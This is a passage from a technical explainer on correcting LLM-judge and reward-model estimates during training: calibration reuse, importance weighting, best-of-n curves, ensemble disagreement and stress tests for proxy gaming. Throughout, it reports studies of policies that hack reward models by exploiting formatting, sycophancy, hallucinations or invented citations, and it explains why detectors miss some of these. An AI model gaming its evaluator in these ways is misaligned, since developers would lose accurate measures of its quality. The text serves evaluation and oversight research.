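Reusing one model's calibration set for another saves labels but can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose the judge passes 83% of a new model's responses, compared with 80% for the old one. With the old model's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for the new model is 74%, almost 6 points above the old model's. But if the judge passes 55% of the new model's bad responses instead of 43%, the correct figure is 66%, which is below the old model's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators justify any shared calibration set and report how a − f differs between the models. A large difference is a strong warning, but a small one is only partly reassuring, since a and f can both change while a − f stays the same.

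All these corrections require some property of the labelled responses to hold for the unlabelled ones too, but the property differs between methods. Prediction-powered inference needs the average of P − G to be equal in the two groups. Rogan–Gladen needs only the error rates a and f to be equal, so the labelled set can contain a different share of good responses. Lee and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its higher variance, because developers often collect calibration labels in advance and reuse them for several test sets.

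Two changes to the example show that neither method is safer in general. In each case, the calibration set stays the same and only the unlabelled responses change:

| Unlabelled responses | True pass rate | Experts alone | Prediction-powered | Tuned | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More are bad; judge's error rates are unchanged | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Quality is unchanged; judge passes 60% of bad responses instead of 43% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

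Rogan–Gladen is exact in the first case and has the largest error in the second, which occurs when the judge starts to mistake more bad responses for good ones. The standard errors would not reveal either problem, because they all assume that the two groups come from the same distribution.

Reweighting can correct for known differences between labelled prompts and users' prompts. If 20% of labelled prompts but 50% of users' prompts involve coding, evaluators can give the coding prompts more weight. Zhang and colleagues extend their method in this way, but they provide only theory for the extension, not experiments. Reweighting still assumes that the model and the judge behave the same way on labelled and unlabelled coding prompts. Choosing the calibration set at random from the responses under evaluation is safer, because labelled and unlabelled responses then differ only by chance. However,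 the correction can become inaccurate as soon as further training changes the policy.

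## Tracking true quality while the model is being trained

In the running example, the judge passed 80% of 10,000 responses, and the Rogan–Gladen correction put their true pass rate at 68%. The judge passed 43% of the bad responses, so its *specificity*, the share of bad responses that it fails, was 0.57. Suppose developers now train the model against this judge and generate 10,000 new responses, of which the judge passes 88%. With the old error rates, the correction gives

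(0.88 − 0.433) / (0.971 − 0.433) = 0.83

But if training has lowered the judge's specificity to 0.30, the judge now passes 70% of bad responses, and the correct calculation is

(0.88 − 0.70) / (0.971 − 0.70) = 0.66

The developers would report that quality had risen from 68% to 83% when it had actually slipped to 66%. They would not see the problem in the standard error, which falls from 0.041 to 0.030, and the 95% interval of 77% to 89% excludes the true figure.

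### Why the judge's error rates change

The judge's specificity can fall even if the judge stays the same, because training changes which bad responses the model writes. Suppose training only makes the responses that the judge passes more common, all by the same factor. Experts still pass 84% of the responses the judge passes and 10.5% of those it fails, so at a judge pass rate of 88% the true pass rate is 0.88 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.105, or about 75%. Bad responses that the judge catches have become rarer and those it misses more common, which lowers its specificity to 0.43 even though the model has found no new exploit.

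The tuned prediction-powered estimate is still correct in this case because it depends on how often experts pass the responses that the judge passes and how often they pass the ones that it fails, and neither rate has changed. In the case where true quality is 66%, the model has learned new ways of satisfying the judge, so experts pass only 73% of the responses that the judge passes. As a result, the tuned estimate is 9 points too high. Both cases produce the same judge pass rate, so no calculation from the verdicts and the old labels can distinguish them.

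Experiments show that scorers lose accuracy on the responses of a policy trained against them. Ono and colleagues found that as a summarisation policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy at ranking the policy's summaries fell towards 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Akter, Shihab and Sharma trained summarisation models against a fixed GPT-4 judge in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026). The correlation between the judge's scores and human judgements fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth.

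### Reweighting old gold labels

Developers can reuse old labels by adjusting how much each one counts. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to give a certain response, that response's label should count twice. This is *importance weighting*, with weight w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), where π is the new policy and π₀ is the policy that produced the labelled responses. Developers can calculate both probabilities from the two versions of the model. The average of w times the gold score over the old responses is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's quality.

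The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted labels can dominate the average. If gold scores are unrelated to the weights, n old labels are worth about as much as

n / (average of w²) = n / (1 + χ²)

fresh ones. The weights average 1 under π₀, so their mean square is 1 plus the χ² divergence. It is also the average of w under the new policy π. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

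log(1 + χ²) ≥ average of log w under π = KL

Hence n old labels are worth at most n/e^KL fresh ones.

| KL divergence from the labelled policy | Most that 10,000 old labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 1 nat | 3,679 |
| 2 nats | 1,353 |
| 4 nats | 183 |
| 6 nats | 25 |
| 10 nats | Less than 1 |

For best-of-1,000, at about 5.9 nats, 10,000 old labels are worth at most 27 fresh ones, and the exact figure is 20. Reinforcement learning often goes much further. At 14 nats, which one of Stiennon and colleagues' final policies reached, even a million old labels are worth less than one fresh label. Reweighting is practical only over short distances. Labels from a checkpoint half a nat away can keep up to 61% of their value, so developers might combine labels from neighbouring checkpoints, but not from the two ends of a long run.

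Ono and colleagues describe a related use of importance weights by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), who apply them when retraining the reward model so that it stays suited to the changing policy. The weights can make that retraining noisy for the same reason.

Reweighting fails silently when the old sample contains no example of a new exploit. Suppose a response that π₀ gave once in a million samples now makes up 20% of the policy's output. The KL divergence is only 2.3 nats, so 10,000 labels could be worth up to about 1,040. They are actually worth 0.25, and there is a 99% chance that none of them covers the exploit. If none does, the weights average about 0.8 instead of 1, which should alert developers. But developers often stabilise the estimate by dividing by the sum of the weights, which hides the shortfall and gives the average quality of all the responses except the exploit.

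### Estimating the whole best-of-n curve from one sample

Best-of-n is a special case because a response's weight depends only on its proxy rank, so developers can estimate the gold score at many values of n from one labelled sample. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe a method they used to do this for a system that answers questions by searching the web. They draw N responses to a question, with N at least as large as n, and give each a proxy score and a gold score. They then pick the response with the highest proxy score from every possible group of n responses and average the gold scores of the selected responses.

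Nobody has to list the groups. Rank the responses from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The response in position i wins a group when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its weight is therefore

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses, the weights are:

| | Lowest proxy | Second | Third | Highest proxy | Estimated gold score |
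|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
| Weight for n = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.525 |
| Weight for n = 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.600 |
| Weight for n = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.525 |
| Weight for n = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |

Four gold labels are enough here to show true quality rising and then falling, though a real estimate needs many prompts. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that samples from the original model are enough to estimate both the true objective and the KL divergence under best-of-n sampling.

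The method needs N gold labels per prompt. According to *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025), developers can reuse these labels to evaluate other reward models on the same responses, since only the ranking changes. They can also buy fewer labels by ranking the responses before labelling them. With N = 1,000 and n = 100, the 50 responses with the highest proxy scores carry more than 99% of the weight, so the other 950 hardly need labels.

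At large n, the estimate depends on very few responses. The labels on a prompt give roughly the same precision as 2N/n independent labels, or about 20 in that example, and when n equals N the estimate uses only one label. The problem is easy to overlook because all the points on the curve share the same labels, which makes a noisy curve look smooth. Recalculating the curve on random resamples of the prompts shows how uncertain it is.

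Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate data, in place of gold labels. This saves labelling but misses errors that both reward models share, as with Bai and colleagues' second model.

### Choosing n near the peak

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use paired proxy and gold scores to find the n at which gold reward peaks. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, first converts each proxy score to its percentile u among the reference policy's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The winner of best-of-n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Treating n as continuous and differentiating the average gold score gives

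slope = average over winners of gold × (1/n + log u)

Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so this slope is the covariance between gold score and log u. Before the peak, winners with higher proxy scores tend to have higher gold scores, and beyond it they tend to have lower ones. The covariance is zero at the peak, so HedgeTune looks for the n where that happens.

The search relies on a theorem that gold reward has at most one turning point as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose a response's gold reward is 1 if its proxy percentile is between 50 and 90 or above 99.9, and 0 otherwise. The average gold reward peaks at 0.61 with n = 3, falls to 0.05 near n = 45, and climbs back to 0.63 by n = 1,000. A search that stopped at the first peak would miss the later rise, and one that began at a larger n could settle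 on the trough. A single peak is guaranteed if expected gold reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy percentile increases, which developers would have to check.

In their more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by that model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. Hacking was more pronounced when labels were flipped and when there was less data. HedgeTune found the peak in gold reward where one existed. In some runs, gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1. In others, it fell or stayed flat before rising at large n, a pattern the researchers call *reward grokking*.

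*Soft best-of-n* picks among the n responses at random but favours those with higher proxy scores, by an adjustable amount. A synthetic test used 60,000 summaries of one post and a proxy made misleading for the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting had a gold reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

The realistic experiment used 12,600 scored responses to each of 800 prompts. That is about 10 million gold scores, which was affordable only because a model supplied them. With human labels, the same loss of precision applies as before, so 10,000 randomly chosen labels give only about as much precision as 200 when estimating quality at n = 100. But developers need to calibrate only once, because best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights. The calibration goes out of date when they change the model or the proxy, or when users start sending different prompts.

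### Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, as in the public benchmark RewardBench. Ono and colleagues even took one of their gold models from near the top of that benchmark. Accuracy counts every pair equally, whereas optimisation depends mostly on the responses with the highest proxy scores. Two invented reward models show how much this can matter, with gold scores again following a standard normal distribution:

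| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of responses; otherwise exact | Adds random noise with the same variance as the gold scores |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 98% | 75% |
| Gold score with best-of-4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Gold score with best-of-100 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Gold score with best-of-1,000 | −2.7 | 2.3 |

Model A is better under light optimisation but fails badly under heavy optimisation, so no single accuracy figure can rank the two models for every use. Accuracy also ignores how far apart scores are, even though rescaling those differences changes the effective strength of a KL penalty.

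The results of Shang and colleagues and of Rafailov and colleagues, described earlier, support this doubt. A best-of-n curve is a more relevant test. With 100 labelled responses per prompt, the subset method would show model A's decline clearly. But the curve, like any forecast from the reference policy's responses, misses exploits too rare to appear in the sample.

### Buying fresh labels during training

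Collecting new gold labels at a checkpoint avoids stale corrections, because the calibration set then comes from the responses being evaluated. But the judge's verdicts save fewer labels after training. In the example, the squared correlation between the judge and the experts falls from 0.395 to 0.16, so the verdicts multiply the effective number of gold labels by only 1.18, down from 1.65. With 200 new labels, the standard error is about 3.1 points.

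The number of labels developers need depends on how small an error or decline they want to detect. With 100 fresh labels, they would detect an error as large as the gap between 83% and 66% about 85% of the time. With 200 labels at each of two checkpoints, they have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 12 points. For the same chance of detecting a fall of 3 points, they would need about 3,300 labels at each checkpoint.

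Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes checkpoints easier to compare, because differences in prompt difficulty cancel out. If the gold scores of two checkpoints on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, developers need roughly half as many labels to compare them as they would with different prompts for each checkpoint. The prompts should stay out of training, or the comparison will favour the later checkpoint.

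Dividing the labels equally among all checkpoints is simple but wasteful when the aim is to choose one checkpoint. Two consecutive checkpoints that differ by a small fraction of a nat have almost the same quality, so it makes sense to space the measurements by how far the policy has moved. Developers with 2,000 labels could use half on ten widely spaced checkpoints and the rest on the two or three that look best. But wide spacing can miss a sudden change, such as the jumps in hack rate in the PRIME study, so developers should keep some labels for when a signal that is easier to collect changes abruptly.

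Picking the checkpoint with the highest estimated quality also biases that estimate upward. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 3.1 points, the highest estimate would exceed the true quality by almost 5 points on average. This is the *winner's curse*, which also affects the choice of a response in best-of-n. Evaluating the chosen checkpoint again with a new set of labels removes the bias from the reported figure.

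Fresh labels can still miss rare exploits. If 1% of responses contain one, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including no exploits. Experts may also approve bad responses, as Wen and colleagues' raters did.

### Disagreement between reward models

Some warning signs cost much less to collect than expert labels. One method is to train several reward models, for example from different random starting points, and track how much they disagree about the policy's responses. Models trained on similar data tend to agree on responses like those in the data, so growing disagreement suggests that the policy is producing responses the data did not cover.

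*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues (2024), used such an *ensemble* during training. According to Ono and colleagues, the policy received a conservative reward, such as the lowest score in the ensemble, and this reduced reward hacking in the setting designed by Gao and colleagues. However, *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), found that policies still exploit irrelevant features when every member of the ensemble rewards those features.

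A short formula shows why. Write the score from reward model k as

score = gold + B + E

where B is the error that all the models share and E is the error specific to model k. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes B, so disagreement contains no information about it. The models can agree perfectly while the policy exploits B.

Ono and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that penalised disagreement among three reward models. The figures are the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to human-written references:

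| Task and policy | Single reward model | Three-model ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 |

The ensemble did worse than the single reward model in all four summarisation settings and better in both instruction settings. Its members were each smaller than the single model, to keep the total size similar, and four of the six ensemble results come from one run each. The smaller members may explain some of the worse results, although larger ones did not help the Pythia 1B policy. The comparison tested training against an ensemble, so it doesn't show how well disagreement between members works as a warning sign.

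Developers can measure disagreement between reward models without any gold labels beyond the preferences used to train them, but they need some more to learn how much disagreement should worry them. Disagreement also becomes a less useful warning if training penalises it, because the policy then moves towards responses the reward models agree on, including those they all overrate.

### Stress-testing the judge

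The stress tests of Akter and colleagues look for one particular shared error, which is credit for formatting. For each response, they create five versions with the same content in a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. They create another five that keep the format but paraphrase or condense the content. Automatic checks discard versions whose meaning has changed too much. Let F be the average drop in the judge's score when the format changes, and C the average drop when the content changes. The test flags a response when

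F / (F + C) > 0.6

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In a legitimate answer from the paper, F is 0.08 and C is 0.15, so the ratio is 0.35 and the test does not flag it. In an exploitative answer, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, because the judge preferred the rewritten content. The ratio is 1.6, which the test flags, although the paper describes the ratio as lying between 0 and 1. A negative C can also make the test fail. If F were 0.10 and C were still −0.12, the ratio would be −5 and the test would pass a response whose content did not raise its score.

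A judge can also produce a large F by scoring the formatted version correctly but underrating the plain one, so a large F doesn't prove that the judge overrates the response. The paper's theorem linking the ratio to the proxy–gold gap assumes this doesn't happen, because its proof drops a term that is negative when the judge underrates the reformatted response.

Akter and colleagues tested a wider system that runs the stress test, tracks judge–human correlation, and checks whether the model's reasoning is valid. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks, using two training methods and two judges, and saved ten checkpoints per run. Three people labelled each of 1,200 response pairs. The system raised its first alarm a median of three checkpoints before the rate at which people preferred the trained model's responses fell below 50%.

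The abstract reports a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that were really gaming) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of gaming cases that the system flagged). Those results are for summarisation with the GPT-4 judge; the overall figures, given in other tables, are 71.7% and 75.2%. Gaming occurred in 17.1% of cases, so at the overall rates the system would catch about 129 of the 171 gaming cases in every 1,000 cases and raise about 51 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.734, compared with 0.687 for disagreement between reward models.

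The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes from games and simulated control tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two figures, on the same number of episodes, for a set of six other detectors. The figures are not independent evidence that the stress test works.

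The stress test is weak against exploits that survive reformatting. On its own, it caught 76% of format-dependent gaming, but only 14% of confident hallucinations, 12% of sycophantic agreement and 18% of invented citations. The correlation tracker, which compares the judge's scores with people's, caught 67% to 71% of these last three kinds. But it needs human scores for the current responses, which the researchers collected at every checkpoint. They propose making human audits optional after an initial calibration on 100 samples, and recommend auditing another 50 when the system flags more than 20% of responses. Without regular audits, the tracker would lack current human scores, and a policy that invents citations could keep raising its score from the judge without triggering an alarm.

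The protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them, yet the reported alarms came at checkpoint 4 with the GPT-4 judge and checkpoint 3 with the Llama judge. To get a warning that early, developers would need to calibrate the threshold on an earlier run and assume that the new run resembled it.
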